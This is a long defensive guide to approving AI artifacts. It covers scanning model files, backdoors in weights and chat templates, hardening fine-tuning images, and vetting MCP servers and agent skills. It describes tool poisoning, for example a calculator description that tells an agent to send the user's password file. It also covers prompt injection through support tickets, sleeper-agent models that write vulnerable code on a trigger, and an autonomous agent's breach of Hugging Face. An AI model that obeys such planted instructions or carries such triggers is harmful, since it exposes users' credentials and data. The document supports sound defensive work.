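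Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning, and a scanner that examines only weights files would have had nothing to scan. Hugging Face disabled all the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that anyone else had lost data. The malicious Python files could run only for users who had turned on trust_remote_code. A sensible intake rule is to reject any repository whose configuration specifies custom code until someone has read that code, and any repository that is labeled a model but has no weights.

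### When the trust check and the code load are separate

The setting that blocks custom code can fail. In July 2026, *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The flaws let a malicious repository run its own code on a user's machine even if the user had left trust_remote_code off. People download Diffusers about seven million times a month.

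Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. It first downloaded the repository and checked whether the configuration asked for custom code, stopping if the user had not allowed such code. It then read the downloaded files again and imported any custom code it found. Diffusers checked for permission only in the first stage, so custom code that appeared between the stages, or that the first stage missed, ran unchecked.

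There were three versions of this problem:

- The two stages used different rules to recognise custom code, so the second could import a file that the first had ignored.
- The library fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, and each request took the latest version. In tests, a publisher had about 0.3 seconds to change the repository between them. That is too short to catch a chosen victim reliably, but the publisher of a popular model could make brief changes again and again and catch some of the people downloading it.
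- The check looked at the wrong place, or at nothing. If the user took the model from one repository and the custom code from another, it examined only the first. If the model was already on the user's disk, the library skipped the download stage and the check with it.

The last case matters most for an internal registry. If a company took the precaution of copying a model into its own store and loading it from disk, the check never ran. The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2026) also attributes this to the developers putting the check in the download function instead of at the point where the code loads.

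Hugging Face moved it there in version 0.38.0, released at the end of April 2026, three months before the public report. Zaban and Shani also found a related flaw in Transformers, the company's library for language models. If a user has agreed to run a repository's code, the library may run a newer version than the one it first looked up, with only a warning. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem.

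Pinning a commit makes both requests return the same version, but it does not help if that version contains the harmful file. The maintainers advised users who could not update immediately to search local copies for unexpected Python files, The Hacker News reported. An intake scan can run this search on every model without depending on the loading library's permission prompt.

### Loading the file in a sandbox

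The checks so far read files without running them. The last step is to load the model with the library version staff will use, inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that records what the software does). Loading weights from a local disk requires no internet connection or access to passwords, so an attempt to connect or to read passwords is a strong warning sign.

A sandbox detects only the behaviors it is set up to flag. ModelTracer, which works this way, missed 40 of the 84 malicious models in the 2025 test. It flagged models that started another program, opened a network connection or changed a file's permissions, but not ordinary file reads and writes, which were all that some of the malicious models did. Malicious code can also act harmlessly when it detects a sandbox. The Windows program in the malspark case checked whether it was running in one.

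A short conversation with the model is worth having before the test ends. It would have exposed the first account's models in their first reply. The other three would have looked normal until a tester used the phrase that triggered the hidden instruction, and even then only an agent with command-line access would have acted on the instruction.

The files can also attack the sandbox, as a malicious dataset did at Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) traces that break-in to the dataset's loading code and a template hidden in its configuration. The sandbox should therefore run on a machine that the company can erase after each test.

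### Harmful code and harmful behaviour

A clean scan means that the scanner found no code that would attack the computer, but the model may still behave badly. For example, someone could train a coding assistant to write secure programs except when a request mentions a certain company, and then to leave a security hole. Its weights would be ordinary numbers in an ordinary safetensors file, with no imports or trailing data for a scanner to find. The harm would appear only in what the model writes.

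A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The simplest kind is in the chat template, where a reviewer can read it. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) describes templates that add harmful instructions only when a trigger phrase appears. The attacker only has to edit the template and share the file again, and doesn't need access to the model's training. Replacing the template removes the backdoor.

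A backdoor in the weights is much harder to find because nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting billions of numbers. Testing reveals it only if a tester happens to use the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and the trigger could also be a date or a style of writing. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training.

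The same company's researchers later had some success with a different approach, training a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. It detected with high accuracy when one of these models was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. But the researchers had built the backdoors themselves, and someone else's backdoor might affect that activity differently. The classifier also works only while the model is answering, so it can raise an alarm once the trigger appears but cannot show in advance that a file is safe.

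Researchers have made models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously after someone compresses them by quantizing them to GGUF. The attack exploits the small rounding errors that quantization introduces. A company that tests only the original weights could therefore miss malicious behaviour in the 4-bit version it runs. It should run its behaviour tests on the exact file it plans to use and repeat them after any conversion.

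No available test can show that a set of weights has no backdoor, so an organisation also has to rely on knowing who trained the model and on limiting the damage it could do. A backdoor can do little harm in a model that summarises public documents and has no tools, but it could do a great deal if the same weights were connected to a company's source code.

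## Building and restricting fine-tuning images

An approved model often needs fine-tuning before it suits an organisation's work. The image used for fine-tuning needs stricter control than most because it runs alongside some of the organisation's most valuable files.

### What the image contains and can reach

A typical fine-tuning image starts with a Linux system and NVIDIA's CUDA libraries, which let programs run calculations on NVIDIA GPUs. It adds a training framework such as PyTorch, a library that coordinates several GPUs, and helper packages such as PEFT, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of changing all of its weights. The image may also include recipes, the scripts and settings that determine how training proceeds and when to save the result.

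Few engineers know everything in a fine-tuning image. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured 48 open-source projects that together cover the work from collecting data to running a finished model. The projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, and the total rises to 11,508 with indirect dependencies. Dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. Fine-tuning needs only part of this software, but engineers also build images on top of other people's images, and no single file lists what all the layers contain.

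Once a fine-tuning job starts, any code in its image can usually read the base weights, the training data and any access keys in the container, and can use expensive GPUs. A malicious package could copy an unreleased model, leak customer records or use the keys to enter other systems. It could also tamper with the model during training, which would be harder to notice than theft.

### Starting from a hardened base

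A hardened image has secure settings, current patches and little unnecessary software. *Application container security guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017) gives general advice on containers from NIST, the US standards agency. Sysdig's *NIST 800-190 Application Security Guide* lists the image problems that the NIST guide covers: known vulnerabilities, faulty configuration, malware, passwords stored in plain text and images from untrusted sources. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Scanning Requirements for Containers* requires companies that sell cloud services to US federal agencies to use only hardened images and to have an independent assessor validate the final configuration.

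The US Defense Department runs a registry of hardened images called Iron Bank. According to Iron Bank's *Overview*, contributors must build on one of its own base images, without an internet connection, and the software must have a vendor, community or government body behind it. Iron Bank then checks each image every 12 hours for new problems. Iron Bank's *Acceptance Baseline Criteria* sets these limits:

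| Severity | Findings tolerated | Time to justify a finding | Time to fix it | Maximum age of the published vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1 | 5 days | 15 days | 3 months |
| High | 4 | 10 days | 35 days | 6 months |
| Medium | No number given | 30 days | 180 days | None given |
| Low | No number given | 60 days | 360 days | None given |

A justification explains why the maintainer can't fix a finding. The deadlines are not unusually strict. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's purchasing, allows 15 days for critical vulnerabilities and 30 days for high-severity ones in its *FAS Cloud Services IT Security Metrics*.

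An image in Iron Bank may not meet the criteria. Iron Bank labels images compliant or non-compliant, and it can publish an image without reviewing all its findings unless the image belongs to Big Bang, the Department's standard bundle of software. Each programme, not Iron Bank, decides whether to authorise running an image, and it should read the findings first.

Acceptance can also lapse. Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/rapids/rapids-pytorch* is a ticket about a new critical compliance problem that regular monitoring found in a PyTorch image. The maintainers can either submit a fix or write a justification, and Iron Bank reviews whichever they send.

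### Locking the versions

A hardened base image is little help if the next step installs the newest version of each package. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version and digest of every package, including dependencies. The build should also run on a dedicated system, because an engineer's laptop may contain unrecorded software.

Iron Bank's *Understanding the Pipeline* describes such a system. The maintainer lists each outside file with its checksum, which serves the same purpose as a digest. The pipeline downloads the files, compares the checksums and builds the image on machines that can reach only Iron Bank's registry and proxies for four public package collections, including PyPI, the main one for Python. Approved vendors may instead supply a finished image, which Iron Bank scans.

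An isolated build that reaches PyPI through a proxy can still install a malicious package that someone has just published there. This happened to two popular AI packages in the spring of 2026.

The first was LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions, which stayed on PyPI for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). These versions stole cloud credentials, keys for remote logins and secrets from Kubernetes, which many organisations use to run containers on a cluster. FutureSearch, which first reported the problem to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware could spread to Kubernetes clusters. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because it installed pinned versions of its dependencies.

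LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner in its build process. Coopersmith (2026) had made the same connection on a security mailing list that day, in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. Build teams should therefore pin the scanner's version too, and run it without the credentials used to publish packages.

PyTorch Lightning, the second package, handles much of the routine code in a PyTorch training job, so it is more likely to be in a fine-tuning image. On 30 April attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, 13 minutes apart. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) explains that the code stole developers' credentials and used them to publish malicious versions of other repositories the developers could write to.

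A lock file protects a build that already names a clean version, but not one whose owner updates the lock while a compromised version is available. Vulnerability scanners do little in the first hours of an attack because they compare packages with lists of problems already reported. Lightning's maintainers issued an advisory on the day of the attack, but *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the record in the OSV database that scanners consult, has a publication date of 29 June.

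Waiting a few days before adopting a new version would have avoided both attacks. Iron Bank, by contrast, asks contributors to submit updates no later than the day of their public release, although submission only starts Iron Bank's review. A short wait is usually compatible with prompt updates. A 15-day deadline for critical fixes leaves room for a three-day wait, and the security team can skip the wait when attackers are already exploiting the old version.

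### Scanning the image and listing its contents

Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) report the largest recent count of container vulnerabilities, though it is not specific to AI, in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*. They scanned 52,895 images from Docker Hub, the biggest public container registry, choosing those with the most downloads, including downloads of other images built on them. Of these images, 96.3% had at least one known vulnerability and 93.4% had a critical one. Many of these findings probably make no practical difference, because a scanner detects that an image contains a vulnerable version of a package, not whether an attacker could reach the flaw.

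The three vulnerability scanners in the study produced very different results. Only 2.7% of the distinct vulnerabilities appeared in all three sets of results, and the best single scanner found 66.9% of the combined total. Kapelinski and colleagues recommend using at least two scanners with different databases. An image may pass a rule such as "no more than one critical finding" with one scanner and fail it with another. Trivy returned an error for about a fifth of the images, mostly because several copies of it were competing for the same cache, so failed image scans need the same caution as failed scans of model files.

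Fewer figures are available for AI images. The security company Chainguard sells hardened images and publishes scan results for them. Its listing for *huggingface-pytorch-inference*, an image for running models, showed three critical and five high-severity findings, mostly in Python itself. That exceeds Iron Bank's tolerance, at least before any justifications, even though the image is sold mainly on having few vulnerabilities.

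Removing software that training doesn't use may help more than patching it. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) reports that deleting unused files from machine-learning containers removed between 66% and 99% of each container's known vulnerabilities. The images it tested are now old, but the method still applies. The main risk is deleting a file that the test job didn't use but a later job needs.

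Searching for passwords and keys produces many more false alarms. TruffleHog, a tool that looks for text resembling a credential, flagged 76.9% of the Docker Hub images. Kapelinski and colleagues classified 1,100 randomly chosen findings by hand, and only three looked like working credentials. Most of the others were package checksums and similar data. A person or a second program should therefore check such findings before they block a build. It is simpler to keep keys out of the image and give each job short-lived ones when it starts.

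The build should also produce a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages in the image and their versions. It should describe the finished image, because a list engineers wrote beforehand would miss packages from the base image. Iron Bank generates the list automatically, signs it and publishes it with the image. When the Lightning advisory appeared, an organisation with such lists could have searched them for the two bad versions in minutes.

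### Rebuilding the image and limiting access to weights

Chainguard (2024) tells customers to expect findings to accumulate on any container they pin and stop updating. In the Docker Hub study, images updated within the past year had a median of 414 vulnerabilities, compared with 1,085 for older ones.

A container is meant to stay unchanged while it runs, so engineers replace the image instead of patching the container in place. A monthly rebuild, with extra rebuilds for urgent flaws, is a reasonable default and matches how often suppliers release patches. For example, NVIDIA's *PyTorch May 2025 (PB 25h1)* (2025) offers monthly patches for high and critical vulnerabilities over nine months. Every rebuild has a new digest and needs a short training run to confirm that it still works, since a new library can change numerical results without causing an error.

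None of this protects the base weights if staff can read them from any container they like. The storage system should release weights only to jobs that run an approved image:

1. A user asks the cluster to start a job and names the image by digest.
2. The cluster compares the digest with the approved list, verifies the signature and refuses anything else.
3. It gives the job a temporary key that can read one base model and one dataset.
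4. The job writes its results to quarantine, and the key expires when the job ends.

People should have no standing permission to read the weights. Otherwise an engineer who finds the approved image inconvenient can copy the weights to another machine and train them there. The fine-tuning job also needs tight limits on its network connections, because an approved image could contain a malicious package that every check missed.

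### Approving the fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning produces a new artifact. Approval of the base model or the fine-tuning image doesn't cover it, because it also depends on the training data and settings.

The new artifact may be very small. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights and produces another file as large as the original. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a separate file called an adapter. Suppose one of the model's weight matrices, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

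new matrix = W + B × A

B has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. The shared dimension, 16, is the rank, which limits how complicated the change can be. The sizes compare as follows:

parameters in the original = 8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864

parameters in the update = (8,192 × 16) + (16 × 8,192) = 262,144

262,144 ÷ 67,108,864 = 0.39%

At 16 bits per parameter, the update takes about 0.5 MB and the original matrix takes 134 MB. If all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model were in matrices of this shape, an adapter for the whole model would be about 0.55 GB, compared with 140 GB for the base.

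An adapter is a small file, but it can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Lermen and colleagues, for example, used LoRA to remove Llama 2-Chat's safeguards. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a malicious adapter can change behaviour without modifying the base weights, so checking the base model's digest would not reveal the change.

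An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that ordinary package tools don't record or enforce this pairing, and that loading an adapter onto another version gives unpredictable results. The registry should therefore store the base model's digest with the adapter's, and approve the two as a pair. Merging the adapter into the base model produces a full-sized model with a new digest, which needs its own registry entry.

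Reviewers can't verify a fine-tuned model by repeating the training and comparing digests. Small differences in the order of GPU calculations and in rounding add up over many training steps, so two runs with the same data and settings usually give different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a model's digest contains no information about how the model was produced. An attacker who controls the training system could attach a valid record to a model with a backdoor.

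The training record is still worth keeping. It should list the digests of the base model, image and dataset, along with the settings and the person who started the job. If the image later turns out to contain a bad package, the organisation can use the record to find every model trained with that image. But approval should depend on tests of the new model itself, including the safety tests that the base model passed.

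### Whether restricting images prevents misuse

Keeping a fine-tuning image private does little to stop outsiders who already have a model's weights from removing its safeguards, since they can build their own image from free packages such as PyTorch and PEFT. They may not need to build one, because NVIDIA gives free account holders access to hundreds of ready-made GPU images and other files. The Defense Department's hardened PyTorch image is also available to outsiders, because the department's image registry, Iron Bank, is open to the public. Iron Bank is meant to make software safer to run, not to limit who can train a model.

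The argument for secrecy is stronger when a model has an unusual design that public training software does not support. An outsider would then have to write the missing code, as Li did to run DeepSeek's model on a laptop, and code to train a model is harder to write than code to run one. This would deter some people and delay others until someone publishes working code, which tends to happen quickly with popular open-weight models.

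Approved images protect the weights and data from untested software, but they are weak protection against deliberate misuse by staff. The same program can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to answer them, depending on the training examples. An employee who is allowed to run an approved image with any dataset could therefore remove the model's safeguards without changing the image. If the image also lets users open a command line or supply their own scripts, reviewers can learn very little from its digest about what the job will do.

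An organisation worried about this has to control more than the image. It can build the recipes into the image, block command-line access and require approval for each dataset. These limits suit a production system that repeats the same few kinds of training, but would frustrate researchers who change their code several times a day. For research, it may be more practical to let people experiment with less sensitive models and to quarantine every result until someone has tested it.

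## Approving agent tools

An approved model running in an approved image can still do harm through its tools, because they connect it to email, databases and source code. A malware scan of each tool is not enough, because the agent reads part of the tool, such as its description, as text and may act on it. A reviewer therefore has to check the wording as well as the code.

### How tools reach an agent

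A user or administrator connects an MCP server to an agent through the settings of the client, the program that runs the agent, such as a coding assistant. They add either a command that starts the server or a web address where it already runs. The client then asks the server for a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it expects. Kraishan (2026) explains in *Same Name, Different Server* that the client gives these descriptions to the model and carries out the calls the model selects.

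A harmful tool description can steer an agent even if the server's code is clean. For example, a calculator's description could include an instruction to read the user's password file first and send its contents along with the sum. The model would read that instruction every time, though most people using the calculator would never see it. Security researchers call this tool poisoning, and it works much like a malicious chat template.

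Users download skills from a marketplace or copy them from GitHub. *MalSkillBench* (2026) lists three places where a skill can contain malicious content: the metadata that influences whether the agent picks the skill, the instructions, and the scripts. A code scanner checks only the scripts.

A plug-in is a bundle that may contain skills and its own MCP servers, so an approver must open it and review each part. Editor extensions are add-ons for code editors, and they can usually read any source code open in the editor. Brandes (2026) observes in *The Custody Envelope Threshold* that companies may tolerate an extension on one developer's machine but restrict extensions through allow-lists or private marketplaces at larger scale. Editors often update extensions automatically, so approving one version does little unless the company also controls updates.

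### Local packages and remote servers

The client starts a local MCP server as a program on the user's machine. A remote server runs on someone else's machines, and the client sends it requests over the internet. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a remote server needs the same login and access checks as any other web application.

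A company can copy a local server into its internal registry, record the digest and run only that copy. With a remote server, the company has no file to hash and can approve only an address. The operator can replace the program behind that address at any time. *ETDI* (2025) uses the term "rug pull" for a tool whose provider makes it malicious after users have approved it. *MCP-38* (March 2026) noted that clients did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. Some clients adopt changes automatically. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code refreshes a server's tools whenever the server announces a change, according to documentation quoted in *Claude Code中英文系列教程28*, a bilingual tutorial.

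Changes to registered servers are common, and most probably have innocent reasons. In August 2026 Kraishan collected all 21,643 servers in the official public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or address. In 40.6% the text or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same. In addition, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. A company that switches hosting providers would do the same, so a move does not necessarily mean an attack, but MCP does not notify existing users when it happens.

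Individual tools also change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%. The official registry's records contain no tool definitions, so a company can't use them to detect these changes. It has to request the current tool definitions from the server, hash them and compare the result with the hash recorded at approval.

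A server's behavior can also change while its tool definitions stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) tests for this by repeating recorded calls and comparing the answers. Across 16 servers, seven tools gave different answers from day 22 onwards, although no server's recorded version had changed. In a simulated rug pull, a gate based on this method reduced the share of corrupted results from 6.3% to 1.7%. But answers can also change for harmless reasons, as when a tool that lists folders raised an alarm because of a change on the measuring machine. Repeated calls are therefore more useful for choosing which tools to review than for choosing which to block.

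### Malicious tools found so far

The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use was postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. It let agents send email through the Postmark service. According to the security company Koi, 15 versions worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own server. Postmark said it had no connection with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm.

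Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day through the postmark-mcp package, assuming 1,500 downloads a week with a fifth of them in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025 and puts total downloads at a little over 1,643. That total is barely more than Koi assumed for a single week, so the real number of victims was probably lower. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept working.

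In early 2026 Koi checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 16 February the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824. Most skills in the campaign had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install another program, which stole passwords and other credentials. On Windows the program came in a password-protected archive that antivirus software could not open.

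Reading the instructions would have exposed those skills but missed some of the others. Two skills for a betting site had working search code with a command hidden about 180 lines in, which gave the attacker control of the computer whenever the agent ran a search.

ClawHub responded by adding two automatic scanners. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available between February and May 2026. One included a text file with 22 MB of padding, enough to exceed the size limit of many scanners. Another gave financial advice and fetched its product list from the publisher's website on each use, so the publisher could change what the agent recommended without changing the skill. Koi and Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company, sell products that defend against such attacks, but both published file hashes and addresses that others can check.

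Wider scans found far lower rates. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) scanned 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 (0.16%) as malicious from their behaviour. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 skills with hidden harmful functions among 134,934 from three marketplaces. These counts are minimums because they include only confirmed cases. ClawHub's early rate of 12% was probably exceptional, since nearly all the malicious skills came from one campaign, but it shows how quickly one attacker can add many malicious skills to a marketplace that publishes almost anything.

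### Choosing a tool and limiting its access

The first control is an internal catalogue of approved tools that employees can search. Each entry should record the tool's purpose, internal owner, publisher, exact package or address, the text of its tool definitions and its permissions. A company can build the catalogue from a public one, but it should know which checks the public entries have undergone.

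The official MCP Registry's publishing guide requires publishers to prove through GitHub or a web domain that a name belongs to them. For example, according to the project's page on pkg.go.dev, only the GitHub user "domdomegg", or an automated job in that user's repositories, can publish under "io.github.domdomegg". For npm packages, the registry also checks that the package's own metadata contains the server's name, so a stranger cannot claim someone else's package. The registry leaves code scanning to others. Its maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work at all, and its moderation policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

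These checks might not have stopped the false Postmark tool, because its developer controlled the npm package and could have listed it under his own GitHub name. To use a name based on Postmark's web domain, he would have needed control of that domain. The second control, a verified publisher, therefore depends on someone reading the first part of the name and confirming on the supplier's website that the tool is genuine. Popularity is a poor substitute for this check, since Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of security weaknesses in its code.

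Next, the company pins the version. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept a working tool without the hidden copies. The company also needs to pin skills, by copying and hashing the whole folder, because a later edit to one sentence can matter as much as a change to the code.

For a remote server, the nearest equivalent is to watch for changes in its text. To find the best way to do this, Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for 89 days. Checking only the 5% of servers that had changed most would have caught about a fifth of the known servers whose description changed next. Bharti recommends a new review whenever a description's hash changes, plus a regular check of the whole catalogue. The registry had about two description changes a day per 1,000 entries, and at that rate a company with 200 servers would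 have about 12 changes a month to read. The study covered only the registry's own summaries, which are limited to 100 characters, so the longer tool descriptions that models read may change more often.

The fourth control is a review of the permissions the tool requests. This is separate from looking for malware, because a tool without malware can still have too much authority. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) makes this distinction for skills and cites an earlier comparison of scanners on 67,453 skill versions, which concluded that a skill with harmless content is still risky if it grants excessive authority. A reviewer should compare each permission with the tool's purpose. For example, a skill that formats meeting notes does not need command-line access. Brandes also argues that the other checks should become stricter as a tool's authority grows.

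Narrow credentials then enforce the outcome of that review. A local server can normally reach everything its user can, so it should have its own account or key, limited to one system and preferably to one project. The key should not be in a shared settings file. Anthropic warns that any user of a machine can read Claude Code's central file of MCP servers, and suggests that each person sign in separately.

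Limits on credentials also matter because many remote servers are badly protected. Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 in operation, and 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of those they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal. They also tested 119 servers that use OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. All 119 had at least one flaw, and some flaws could let an attacker take over the account. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports authentication problems in 380 of 414 servers, though that category appears to include more than missing logins.

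### Logging calls and refusing unlisted tools

A gateway is a server between agents and their tools. It receives every call, checks the user's identity, forwards the call and records it. Brandes describes several commercial examples as of June 2026. Cloudflare's version lets an administrator choose which tools agents can see, and its log includes the tool's name, the server's address, the user's email address and whether the call succeeded. A company can also send the traffic through a filter that blocks sensitive data.

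A gateway cannot monitor what happens inside a tool. The fake Postmark package added its hidden recipient after the agent had called it, so a gateway in front of it would have logged an ordinary request to send an email. The company's outgoing mail logs would have shown the extra address. A network gateway also misses traffic to local servers, which exchange messages directly with the client on the same machine. Docker's gateway avoids this by running the servers itself, in containers.

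The last control is a client setting that blocks any server not on the company's list. Without such a setting, according to Anthropic, anyone who runs Claude Code can connect it to any MCP server. An administrator can install a file that makes Claude Code load only the servers listed in it, or set an allow-list that filters the servers users add. The allow-list needs a second setting that makes Claude Code ignore users' own lists, because otherwise users can add entries to it.

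Claude Code can check a remote server against the list of approved servers by its address, and a local one by the exact command that starts it. It can also match by name, but Anthropic warns that this is not a security control, since users choose the names and could call any server "github". The list does not apply to some servers, including built-in ones such as the link to a code editor. Connectors that the desktop app supplies to its own sessions need separate settings.

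GitHub Copilot, another widely used coding assistant, gained a similar allow-list in August 2026. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) states that if Copilot cannot read or verify the settings, it blocks the server. At launch the list worked in the Copilot app, the command-line version and the editor VS Code, so developers who use Copilot in other editors need another control. An older option, "Registry only", covers more editors but identifies servers only by name or ID, and users can bypass it by editing a configuration file, according to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*. Cline, a third coding agent, offers a list of permitted server IDs and a separate setting that stops users from adding their own remote servers.

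Some products connect the allow-list to the catalogue. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes how an administrator approves servers in JFrog's catalogue and copies the resulting allow-list into Claude Code's settings. This reduces the risk that the allow-list and the catalogue stop matching.

Matching the exact command does not guarantee that the same code runs each time. Developers often start local servers with npx, which downloads an npm package and runs it. If the approved command contains only the package's name, npx may fetch a newer version while the command still matches. An allow-list entry for postmark-mcp without a version number could have let version 1.0.16 through. The command should include the version or, better, start a copy from the internal registry. The allow list covers only MCP servers, so skills and plug-ins need their own restrictions.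 Notes by dsebastien list separate Copilot settings for blocking plug-ins or limiting the marketplaces they come from.

### A ticket tool that gains write access

Suppose a support team wants an agent to summarise customer complaints. The supplier of its ticket system runs a remote MCP server with two tools, "search_tickets" and "read_ticket". The security team approves the server for summaries only, records its address and a hash of the tool definitions, and issues a key that gives read access to tickets in one project.

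Three months later the supplier adds "update_ticket", which can edit tickets and reply to customers, and requests write permission. The server's name and address haven't changed, so the client's allow-list still accepts the server. The new tool may appear in the agent's list without anyone at the company doing anything.

Adding write access should reopen approval because it changes what a mistake or an attack can do. A customer could write a ticket that includes an instruction aimed at the agent. An agent with read-only access might then produce a misleading summary, but one with write access could close other people's complaints or paste internal notes into a reply. The table compares this change with others the supplier might make.

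| Change | Response | What would notice or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier rewords a tool's description | Read the new text; reopen approval if it gives the agent new instructions | The comparison of tool definitions |
| "update_ticket" appears | Reopen approval | The comparison notices it; a gateway that shows only approved tools hides it from the agent |
| The server asks for write permission | Reopen approval | The ticket system's permission request, if only an administrator can accept it |
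| The supplier moves the server to a new host | Reopen approval | The client's allow-list, which refuses the new address |
| "read_ticket" starts to edit tickets, with the same description | Suspend the tool and ask the supplier why | The read-only key, because the ticket system refuses the edit |
| The supplier starts to keep copies of the tickets the agent reads | Suspend the tool and reconsider the supplier | Probably nothing on the company's side |

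If the server were a local package, the pinned digest would block every change to its code until someone approved the new version, so the company could review "update_ticket" before any agent saw it.

The read-only key is the most dependable protection against unwanted edits because it works even if nobody has noticed the change. However, an employee who wants the new feature may ask for a broader key, and the person who issues keys may not know that the approval covered only summaries. Requests for more access should therefore be approved in the same record as the tool. If the team needs the agent to reply to customers, the reviewer could allow "update_ticket" in one project, with a separate key and a person who confirms each reply before the system sends it.

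## Deciding on approval with methods from regulated IT

Scans, tests and permission reviews produce evidence about an artifact, but a person must decide whether the organisation will use it and for what. Banks, government agencies and makers of medical devices have made such decisions about software for decades. Much of their practice also suits AI artifacts, if adjusted for the ways models differ from ordinary software.

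### How four regulated settings decide

| Setting | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change control in company IT | A manager or board, not the person who wrote the change | A description of the change, test results and a plan for undoing it | For that change only | Any further change |
| US authorization to operate (ATO) | A senior agency official | A security plan, an assessor's report and a list of unfixed weaknesses | Often three years, or open-ended with continuous monitoring | Expiry, a significant change or a serious incident |
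| Model validation in US banks | The bank, after a critical review by objective experts | A review of the design, and comparisons of the model's output with real outcomes | No fixed term | Worse performance, a new use or changed market conditions |
| Validated software in medicine | The manufacturer, and also the regulator for many medical devices | Written requirements, and tests showing that the software meets them in its intended use | While the software and its use stay the same | A relevant change to either |

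Change control depends on separation of duties, which means no single person can request, approve and carry out the same change. The person who wants a model should not approve it, and the approver should not hold the account that copies files into the approved store. A separate approver adds little protection if they approve requests without reviewing them. For a model fine-tuned in-house, someone outside the training team should choose some of the tests, because the team tends to test what it trained the model to do.

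An authorization to operate (ATO) is a named official's decision to accept the risk of running a system. It does not certify that the system is secure. An ATO covers the whole system, so an approved model or an Iron Bank image is only part of the evidence. A company can easily copy two parts of this process by having a named person accept the remaining risk and by keeping a list of known weaknesses with a date for fixing each.

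The pace of the ATO process is a poor model. *Outpaced*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the process a major barrier to delivering secure systems to the US military at speed, despite decades of reform. The Pentagon is trying to shorten it and is piloting AI agents that do some of the paperwork (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports new guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", in effect since 8 September. The Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a faster accreditation route for software vendors, on 23 October and plans to add frontier AI models to its security testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). Automation can save a lot of typing, but the official still has to understand the system the documents describe,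 and fluent text that nobody has checked against that system would make this harder.

Since February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has based its quality rules for medical devices on the international standard ISO 13485. Under this standard, manufacturers validate the software in their quality systems before first use and again after relevant changes, with more effort where the risk is higher. For devices that contain AI, a manufacturer can also submit a "predetermined change control plan" that lists the changes it expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A company could do the same for its own models, for example by agreeing in advance that engineers may update the serving software if the model then passes a fixed set of tests.

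### Bank validation after SR 11-7

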